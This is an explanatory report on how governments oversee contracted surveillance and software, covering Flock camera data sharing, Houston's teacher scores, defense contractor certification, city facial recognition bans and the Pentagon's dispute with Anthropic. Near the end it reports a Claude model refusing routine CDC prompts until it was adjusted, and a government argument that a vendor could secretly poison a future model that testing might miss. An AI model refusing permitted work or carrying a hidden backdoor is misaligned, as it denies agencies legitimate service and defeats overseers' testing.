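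The last sentence gives the city power over agencies it has no contract with, because the vendor controls their access. City staff wouldn't need to check every search. If 2% of searches were improper, a random check of 50 a month would include at least one improper search about 64% of the time, and three months of checks would do so about 95% of the time. The check works only if the proof is something like a police report rather than another typed reason.

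### What Flock changed

Flock first responded to the early reports by restricting access to the data. It stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. It told California agencies that they could no longer share data with out-of-state or federal bodies, even by mistake, and that a filter would block searches containing prohibited keywords. In August 2025 it paused the federal pilots, gave federal users a separate label and removed them from statewide and nationwide searches.

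The block on sharing is more useful than the filter, which an officer can avoid by choosing another word. The block also works before the data leaves, whereas a log helps only if somebody reads it afterwards. The University of Washington evidence gives some support for tight settings, since the three jurisdictions with no documented exposure all limited access to agencies in the state. However, Renton had the same limit on paper and still had documented exposure.

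A larger set of changes followed in August 2026. By January 1, 2027, police customers must adopt a tool that flags unusual search behavior and locks the user out until the department has reviewed it. Officers must enter a code from their records system that links each search to a case. The standard data retention period falls from 30 days to seven, and customers can choose which offenses outsiders may search for. The ACLU thought the shorter period could help but dismissed most of the other changes as "retreads." Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has litigated over the cameras, said that judges, not police officers, should decide who gets searched. Because the searching officer's own department still does the review, the tool could catch an officer tracking a partner but would do little to catch a department that has decided to help ICE.

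Flock also made at least four changes to its standard contract terms in the seven months to February 2026, by Stanley's (2026) count. One removed a sentence saying the company "shall not sell" customer data. Flock responded that the new terms neither allowed it to sell the data nor expanded its rights. In August, it restored the promise not to sell. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) explains that the new terms also make unauthorized sharing a "prima facie breach," which means it counts as a breach unless Flock can show otherwise. A customer who finds such sharing in a log therefore has grounds for a claim.

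The new promise applies only to customers whose contracts refer to Flock's online terms. Customers who signed a fixed agreement keep its terms, which may include the old license to disclose data. Haley, the company's chief legal officer, also notes that questionnaires do not alter the agreement. A city that relied on a vendor's answers to a form such as the GovAI FactSheet would therefore have to copy those answers into the contract to make them binding.

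Flock puts most of the responsibility on its customers. Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) complained that the Washington researchers had never contacted the company. It said that each customer has "complete control" over sharing and that Flock never shares data without the customer's knowledge or permission. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers "No." The company is right that many of the searches came through settings that cities had chosen, and that police use the cameras to find missing people and killers. But its claim about customers' knowledge is hard to reconcile with the department that didn't know about CBP, or with Langley's admission that the system lacked separate federal permissions.

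### Leaving Flock

Austin, Syracuse, Berkeley, Evanston, Oak Park, Scarsdale and Sedona canceled or suspended their Flock contracts in 2025. Departures sped up in 2026. Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026) reported in July that the Los Angeles police had left. Counts vary depending on what they include. DeFlock, which opposes the cameras, listed more than 50 agencies that had canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Flock said in late 2025 that it worked with more than 6,000 communities, so even the higher count is about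 4% of them.

KOGO News' headline *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026) overstates San Diego's move to end the contract. The article covers a vote by a council committee, not the full council.

Some cities had trouble ending their Flock contracts. Evanston announced that it would terminate its contract effective September 26, 2025. According to the Illinois Times, Flock contested the termination as a violation of the contract and argued that CBP might have used the data for matters other than civil immigration enforcement. The company then reinstalled cameras, and the city covered them up. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Feder (2026) recounts that the hardware in Plymouth was still standing a month after the city canceled, and that the police chief unplugged it. Feder had a personal interest because the cameras had wrongly flagged him.

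Renton's contract ended on November 2, 2026, more than 16 months after the Border Patrol searches in its log. KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026) reports that the city installed its 24 cameras in 2024. Flock Safety's order form for nearby Monroe has a first term of 24 months, so Renton may have waited for a similar term to run out.

Switching vendors doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Illinois later found that Forest Park police had shared license plate data with CBP through a Motorola Solutions system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

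### A score nobody at the school district could check

Flock's customers could open their logs. Houston's school district bought a system whose workings it could not examine at all.

The district rated teachers partly by their scores from EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which it licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then converted the difference into a statistic used to sort teachers into five bands, from well above to well below average. Low scores could contribute to a dismissal. SAS treated its source code and algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers.

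In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge threw out several of the teachers' union's claims but let it go to trial on its argument that the district was taking away teachers' jobs without due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Mistyped data or faulty code could make a score wrong, but teachers had no way to check their scores and so could not challenge them. The district didn't verify the scores either.

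Even if the formula had been published, a teacher would have needed the code and the data behind all the other teachers' scores, including their students' test results, to check her own. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students, so correcting one could change everyone else's. The district said that for this reason it would not promptly recalculate a score even when somebody had found a mistake.

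The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that a company may keep its secrets, but a public body may not base high-stakes decisions on them if affected people can't contest the result. When the case settled later in 2017, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid the union's legal fees of $237,000.

The teachers won on a constitutional claim that did not depend on the contract. The resident who was given the wrong rent-help deadline may have no such claim. The district could have dealt with the problem earlier and more cheaply by requiring SAS, in its contract, to let an outside statistician, bound to secrecy, rerun a sample of scores each year from the original data. That would have caught calculation errors and kept the code private. It would not have settled whether growth in test scores is a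 fair measure of teaching, and teachers would still have had to trust the statistician. A teacher facing dismissal would probably also need the right to have her own score recalculated.

### Contractors who graded their own security

The US Defense Department has tried both self-reporting and outside inspection to enforce the same security requirements. Since the end of 2017, its contracts have required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to follow 110 security requirements from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, including multifactor login, encryption and regular checks for weaknesses. For years, a company complied largely by signing the contract and writing a security plan, which could list requirements it had not yet met and when it would meet them.

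When the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors in 2019, it found that some did not consistently use multifactor login or strong passwords, or fix known weaknesses. It also criticized the department's contracting offices for not checking before award that companies' networks met the standard, even though the requirement was precise and a breach would have been easy to detect.

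In late 2020 the department began requiring companies to score themselves and post the result in a government database. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors checked some companies, but most graded themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, posted a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it hired put the figure at −142 the following year, but the company did not correct its entry until 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. It later paid to settle a false-claims case. One case is weak evidence about the average contractor, but it shows that a score wrong by 246 points could stay in the database for more than two years.

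The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds inspection to the existing requirements. It has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself every year against 15 simple requirements.
- **Level 2** covers the sensitive information described above and all 110 requirements. Some contracts accept a self-assessment, but most are meant to need a certificate from an accredited private assessor.
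- **Level 3** adds further requirements for the most sensitive programs, with government inspectors.

The department announced the scheme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and began writing it into contracts on November 10, 2025, at first requiring mostly self-assessments. Under the rule's schedule, on November 10, 2026, outside certification at Level 2 became a general condition of new contracts that need it. Level 3 follows a year later, and the requirement reaches all applicable contracts in November 2028. The prime contractor must pass the requirement to subcontractors that handle the protected information. The department estimated that about 35% of the companies affected would need a Level 2 certificate and that more than 60% would remain at Level 1, where they still assess themselves.

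Small suppliers have complained that the cost of outside certification could drive them out of defense work. Companies pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors some reason to be lenient. To counter this, the rules bar assessors from certifying companies they have recently advised and require assessing firms to pass a government inspection. A company can still win a contract with a conditional certificate if it scores at least 88 out of 110, has already met the most important requirements, and fixes the rest within 180 days.

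An AI buyer could copy CMMC's structure more easily than its content. CMMC assessors check a list of 110 items, and an item such as whether a server requires a second login factor has a clear answer. No comparable list exists for whether a chatbot gives safe advice, so an assessor would have to use whatever criteria the contract set. CMMC also certifies a company's security and does not cover the behavior of the software it sells. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, and between inspections the department relies on a senior company official's yearly statement that the company still meets the requirements.

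## City bans on facial recognition

Logs and inspections help a government tell proper uses of a system from improper ones. Some cities have tried to avoid that work by banning a technology, and facial recognition is the main example. The software measures a face in a photo or video and searches a database of mug shots, driver's licenses or web images for similar faces. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using it, according to MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post.

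### Bans, conditions and approvals

A city ban on facial recognition forbids officials to buy or use the technology, apart from any exceptions listed in the law. A ban on buying alone would still let police accept the product as a gift or a free trial, so most of these laws also forbid using it.

A use condition in a contract permits a technology but limits how the customer may use it. Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images copied from websites, prohibits its police customers from sharing their access with other agencies. That term binds the customer, but not an officer from another department who asks the customer for help.

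A surveillance-oversight ordinance lets a city use a surveillance technology once elected officials have approved a policy for it. In San Francisco, a department writes an impact report, a city technology committee holds a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors (the city council) votes. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department needs this approval even to apply for a surveillance grant, borrow equipment, or make an oral agreement to receive surveillance data regularly from an outside party.

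San Francisco put a ban on facial recognition and an oversight process for other surveillance technology into the same 2019 law. License-plate readers and gunshot sensors go through the approval process, and the police publish yearly reports on them, but facial recognition has no approval route.

### Is a ban easier to enforce?

The argument that a ban is easier to enforce than a condition depends on four claims:

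1. Any use is a breach, so nobody has to judge whether a particular search was proper.
2. People outside the police can find out that a search took place.
3. Someone who finds out can obtain a remedy.
4. The ban covers every route by which the police could get the same result.

Almost any use of banned facial recognition is a breach, so a city can usually prove a violation without measuring how well the system performs. Chicago could not easily have proved that its gunshot detectors fell short of 90%, because the result depended on the formula. Exceptions to a ban still require some judgment. San Francisco allows a department to receive a face match it did not ask for, provided it logs the event, so whether a breach occurred can depend on what an officer said in a phone call.

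The claim that outsiders can find out about face searches is much weaker. MacMillan reports that investigators rarely mention the searches in police reports, and that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about them. A ban can even make detection harder. A city that licenses the software has invoices and may have search logs to inspect. When a neighboring department runs the search for a city with a ban, that department may have the only log.

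Remedies and alternative routes depend on how a city drafts its law, and the cities drafted theirs differently.

Supporters of bans also make arguments that don't depend on enforceability. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation considers the technology too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that good oversight could ensure appropriate use (quoted in Fortune, 2019). If that is right, a ban gives up useful leads to prevent abuses that rules could have prevented.

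### Four ordinances

San Francisco's ban was the first in a major American city. MIT Technology Review reported that it had little immediate effect on police work because the police weren't using the technology when it passed. The ban covers city departments, so shops and landlords may still scan faces. It also exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

San Francisco had to amend its law within months. The Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition, including many ordinary phones, if they needed the device for other work, could not delete the feature and did not use it. It also rewrote the enforcement section. Anyone affected by a violation may sue the city, but must first give written notice and wait 30 days. If the department corrects the violation in that time, the person has no claim. A plaintiff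 who wins can get a court order and legal fees, but the section provides no damages.

This works well for a continuing violation, such as a camera that a department refuses to take down, but poorly for a single face search, because the search is over in minutes and the department can correct the violation by promising not to repeat it.

Oakland adopted an oversight ordinance in 2018 and added a ban on facial recognition in July 2019. Its law forbids city staff to run or request face searches. Oakland also lets people sue for damages of at least $1,000 if the city used surveillance technology on them unlawfully, which gives residents a reason to sue over even a single search.

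Boston's council passed its ban unanimously in June 2020. City officials may not use face surveillance or ask a third party to use it for them. They may still use evidence that another body produced with the technology, as long as nobody in Boston's government requested it. That exception is narrow on paper, but here too, applying it depends on knowing who made the request.

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 with two ordinances. One covers city bureaus. The other bans private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, with exceptions that include unlocking a personal device. A person harmed by a business's violation can recover their losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. None of the other three cities regulated private use in this way.

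### Asking another department

The simplest way for police to get around a ban is to ask police in a place without one to run the search. San Francisco's police acknowledged at least five such requests. Two officers asked a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among law enforcement agencies, to help identify suspects in a robbery, an assault and stabbings in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches returned a match. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations, most of them by two officers.

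The department told MacMillan that the requests broke the law and that it had not authorized them. The department faced no consequences from the city and would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. The board learned of the searches from the annual report that the law's oversight provisions require, so detecting violations of the ban depended on the reporting rules.

Some people doubt that the list is complete. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said officers commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to nearby agencies, which might run the photos through facial recognition and send back a name without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." The regional fusion center's director said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match. If Boudin is right, the exception for unrequested matches would cover many of these cases, as long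 as the police logged them.

The law's wording could also cause a problem because it prohibits face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device." Read literally, that might not cover a search on Daly City's computer. The San Francisco police didn't take that position, but a city could avoid the question by using the word "request," as Oakland does.

In 2021, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, obtained documents about the outsourced searches, and it sued in 2024. The suit alleges violations of the ban and 42 failures to give notices the law requires, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The group says it notified the city of the problems and the city never corrected them. An ordinary resident whose photo the police had sent to Daly City would probably never have known to complain.

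Austin's council had anticipated outsourcing, so its 2020 resolution also prohibits using "information obtained" from facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger that the city manager approves. Austin officers nevertheless received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview subscription. They had requested at least six of those searches by email. One detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who could run facial recognition searches.

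Clearview's contract term was no more effective than the city's ban. The company forbade customers to share access, but they could still export results from its software. After Clearview announced limits on exports, the Leander officer appears to have pasted images into emails. The Austin police said they would review the cases. The Post found the emails through public records requests and confidential sources.

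Pittsburgh councilman Ricky Burgess had predicted this when his city passed a ban in 2020. He said Pittsburgh could use facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, and that the council had "no control over it whatsoever."

### Free trials

Clearview also bypassed police purchasing offices by offering free trials to individual officers, often without their departments' knowledge. BuzzFeed News reported in April 2021, based on company data through February 2020, that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies had used or tried the software. Some agencies first learned of this use when reporters called.

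Those searches show why a rule triggered by a purchase order would miss a lot of use, but their total doesn't measure evasion because most took place in cities without a ban. San Francisco's law covers free trials because it applies to any "access," but someone must still notice when an officer uses a personal login. The free transcription tool that a city employee used in Johnson and colleagues' study posed the same problem.

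### A camera network with no contract

In New Orleans, police obtained live face tracking from a nonprofit that the city neither hired nor paid.

The New Orleans City Council first banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local newsroom revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches in violent-crime investigations. A second ordinance that August added reporting rules. Its sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each request, but The Lens reported that the council dropped that requirement after judges objected.

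Under the new rules, police sent a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. A federal audit found 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a match that helped investigators, according to ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Officers told the auditors that the delays and low odds made them reluctant to ask again.

Police had a faster source in Project NOLA, a camera network that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It has about 5,000 cameras on private property. Lagarde began adding cameras that could recognize faces in early 2023, and by 2025 the network had about 200 of them. When a camera recognized someone on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent officers the person's name and location.

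The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) linked the network to dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Project NOLA said it played a part in at least 34 arrests. The police mentioned none of these cases in their required reports to the council, and most of the arrest reports that the Post obtained did not disclose the face matches.

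The city had no contract with Project NOLA, so it had no audit right, accuracy standard or termination clause. Lagarde chose who went on the watch list. Nobody has published an error rate, but even a low one matters when cameras scan so many faces. If they scanned 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, they would send ten false alerts a day.

Whether the police broke the ordinance is disputed. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde's alerts to a neighbor who looks out of her window and reports a crime. The ordinance did let police use face matches that others volunteered, but officers weren't always passive recipients. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde photos and asked for help. Lagarde identified a suspect, added him to the watch list and alerted police when a camera detected him days later. A police sergeant said the detective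 had wanted only video footage.

The ordinance also barred police from using facial recognition as a general surveillance tool. But The Marshall Project (2025) noted that the 2022 rules were based on the assumption that police would do the searching. San Francisco's approval process covers even an oral agreement to receive surveillance data regularly, so it would have come closer to covering this arrangement. Portland's ban on private use might have applied to a camera inside a bar, but it is less clear whether it would have applied to a camera over the door that scans the street.

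Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the automated alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns. The Post had begun requesting records about them in February. But in December, WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reported that Project NOLA still had about 250 people on its "hot lists" and was sending police "unsolicited" tips. The word "unsolicited" makes these tips sound more like a neighbor's report, although Lagarde knows whom the police want.

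Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a city system because its hosts can unplug their cameras at any time. The people who walk past a bar have no such control over its camera.

### Where the bans stood in 2026

New Orleans never resolved whether to authorize live facial recognition. A council member introduced an ordinance to allow it in May 2025, but the council delayed the vote and then withdrew the measure after a local campaign, according to an organizer interviewed by Vogel in *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own system, but the idea stalled, partly because people feared that federal or state agencies would take control of it. In August 2026 the city also declined to apply for a federal policing grant that required cooperation with immigration enforcement, according to Ludwig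 (2026) in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, loosened San Francisco's oversight of police surveillance technology without repealing the city's ban on facial recognition, which applies regardless of the other provisions in its chapter of the city code. Police can now use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy, and then keep using it unless the Board of Supervisors votes to disapprove. Previously, they could not start until the board had voted in favor. In a 2026 ordinance on electronic trackers, the board noted that the police pilot was ending and that police could keep using the trackers unless the board voted to disapprove.

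Federal agencies may now offer local police another way to use facial recognition despite a city ban. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document that outlines plans to give local officers the software immigration agents use. An officer in a city with a ban could then search a face without the city buying software or a neighboring department running the search. If the app ran on a federal phone, whether San Francisco's ban applied could depend on the words "City-issued."

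### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Three large technology companies withdrew from parts of the police market within four days in June 2020. On June 8, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. On June 10, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. On June 11, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

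The companies have kept these promises to different degrees. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video, though it was not clear that this involved matching faces. Microsoft has kept its restriction, and in 2024 it added a ban on facial recognition by or for American police to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service. IBM's promise was the narrowest. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office that included face matching. IBM said the platform was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

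The companies announced their pauses about two weeks after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, and the nationwide protests then under way best explain the timing. The city bans are a weaker explanation, because only a handful of cities had passed one by then, and San Francisco's was already a year old. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests can't explain the timing, since the first known case did not become public until later that month. The protests also led Austin to pass its ban in June 2020, so the bans and the pauses partly shared a cause.

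The companies had already faced other pressures. Researchers had shown in 2018 and 2019 that commercial systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and Amazon's own employees and shareholders had objected to police sales. City bans may have made the companies more wary of the business. Leaving also cost them little revenue, because specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview supplied much of the police market. Those specialists kept selling, so a department that lost one supplier could go to another.

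### The Clearview settlement

The lawsuit that most clearly affected a vendor was brought in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get consent before collecting a person's faceprint, the set of measurements that identifies a face. It lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The ACLU sued Clearview under the law in May 2020.

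The May 2022 settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its faceprint database. It also barred the company from selling that access to any state or local government body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview agreed to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' approval, a practice that purchasing rules had missed.

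Part of the settlement repeated a commitment Clearview had made in May 2020, when it was facing an earlier Illinois suit and announced that it would cancel its private customers' accounts. The settlement made that commitment enforceable in court, so Clearview could no longer reverse it on its own. Federal agencies and police outside Illinois could remain customers, and Leander's officer was running searches for Austin after the settlement took effect. The five-year restriction in Illinois ends in May 2027.

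The Illinois law succeeded here because it bound the vendor directly and let ordinary people sue for damages, whereas the city bans mostly bind the buyer. For example, a company that sells facial recognition to Daly City does not break San Francisco law when a San Francisco officer asks Daly City to run a search.

### Detroit kept the technology

Detroit bought facial recognition in 2017 and has kept it. Its civilian police board adopted rules in September 2019 that limited searches to serious crimes such as violent felonies and home invasions, and barred live tracking of people on the street.

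In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A state police search had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry security image. Detectives put the photo in a lineup, which they showed to a security contractor who had seen only the store's video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. Police arrested him after the new rules were in place, though the search was done earlier.

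The rules also failed to prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police accused her of a carjacking after a face search and a photo lineup. The 2019 rules allowed the search because carjacking is a violent crime. The problem was how police used the result. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, which makes a witness more likely to choose the wrong person from a lineup.

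Williams's settlement with the city in June 2024 addressed that weakness. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to these terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting a face match in a lineup.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's errors and its higher rate of mistakes on people of color.
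- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Unlike a resident who relies on a city's contract with its vendor, Williams is a party to the agreement and can go back to court if the police break it. The terms also cover events that leave records, so if the police disclose a face search, a defense lawyer can compare its date with the date of a lineup and ask what other evidence existed.

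There is little evidence yet on whether the new terms work. Detroit had three publicly known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition between 2019 and 2023, or about 0.6 a year. At that rate, two and a half years with no new case would happen by chance more than one time in five, so a lack of new cases since the settlement would be weak evidence that the terms work. Known cases also undercount wrongful arrests because most surfaced through lawsuits. The review of old warrants could provide better evidence, since it covers arrests whether or not anyone sued. A city with a ban has no comparable files to review, and San Francisco's five acknowledged searches came from officers who were not supposed to be searching.

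## Limits that AI companies place on government use

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of facial recognition in 2020 mostly by declining to sell it. A company can also sell to a government under terms that forbid certain uses. The best-documented test of such terms is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Two federal courts have ruled on it, and one published a 59-page order that sets out most of the evidence.

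### What Anthropic sold

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a repost of an early decision in the case. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, also through platforms run by companies that accepted Anthropic's usage policy. That July, Anthropic signed its other-transaction agreement directly with the Pentagon.

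In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy.

Claude Gov had less protection. Its monitor only recorded a risk score for each prompt and couldn't change what the model did, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic had also loosened the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers, and by January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Throughout, Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without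 a person deciding).

Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or otherwise directly see how it used the model. Once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. A deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can only replace it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

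If the Pentagon had broken either ban, Anthropic would have had to hear about it from somebody else, because it had no logs. Renton's police at least had logs of who was searching their license-plate cameras, whether or not anyone read them. Anthropic could have refused to supply the next model and made a claim under the policy, probably against the platform company that had accepted it, but the installed copy would have kept running.

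Asking about the government's use of Claude was also risky for Anthropic, although a seller that can't see how a buyer uses its product has few other ways to find out. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive said something to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers that the Pentagon took as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the use was wrong. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection. A Pentagon official still cited the remark as evidence of a "hostile posture."

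### Refusals at the CDC

A limit built into the product doesn't depend on anyone noticing a breach, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from CDC staff. Lin's order doesn't describe the prompts, but questions about dangerous pathogens are routine at a disease agency and could look alarming from an anonymous customer.

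Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suit the CDC's mission, and later told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved." Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had imposed the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

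The episode does support the narrower complaint that an agency can lose part of a service because of a default setting it never negotiated. GSA's first draft clause, which banned policy-based refusals, would have addressed some of these cases. An agency could also have the vendor test the model before launch on questions that agency staff typically ask.

### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memo, which told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

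The standard does not change existing statutes, but it removes any limits the vendor would add to them, so it has the most effect where statutes are unclear or do not address a use. In those areas, Pentagon lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often for operations that outsiders never hear about.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and early March. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the banned weapons uses, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to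 another supplier.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." If his account is accurate, the offer was a bad one, because any commander would dislike having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

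Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without restrictions. The threats were at odds because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

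### Two designations

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose that ban.

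The formal paperwork is dated March 3 and relies on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal purchasing more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day.

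The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the differences mattered in court. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 act covers "any person" instead of an adversary, adds extracting data to the list, and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate."

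On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

Lin blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts such as hacking rather than open positions on contract terms.

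The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim once Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that any AI supplier could in theory poison a model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

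The reply about testing is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few hundred clean trials can't rule out a rare failure, and a deliberately hidden one would be even harder to find. But that is a reason to worry about every vendor, including those that accept any lawful use, and the Pentagon kept buying from those vendors.

Lin's order lets the Pentagon choose other suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but forbids it from punishing the company beyond that. She did not hold that the government must respect a vendor's usage policy.

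### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had signaled a different view of the case on April 8, when a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal over contract terms. At the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

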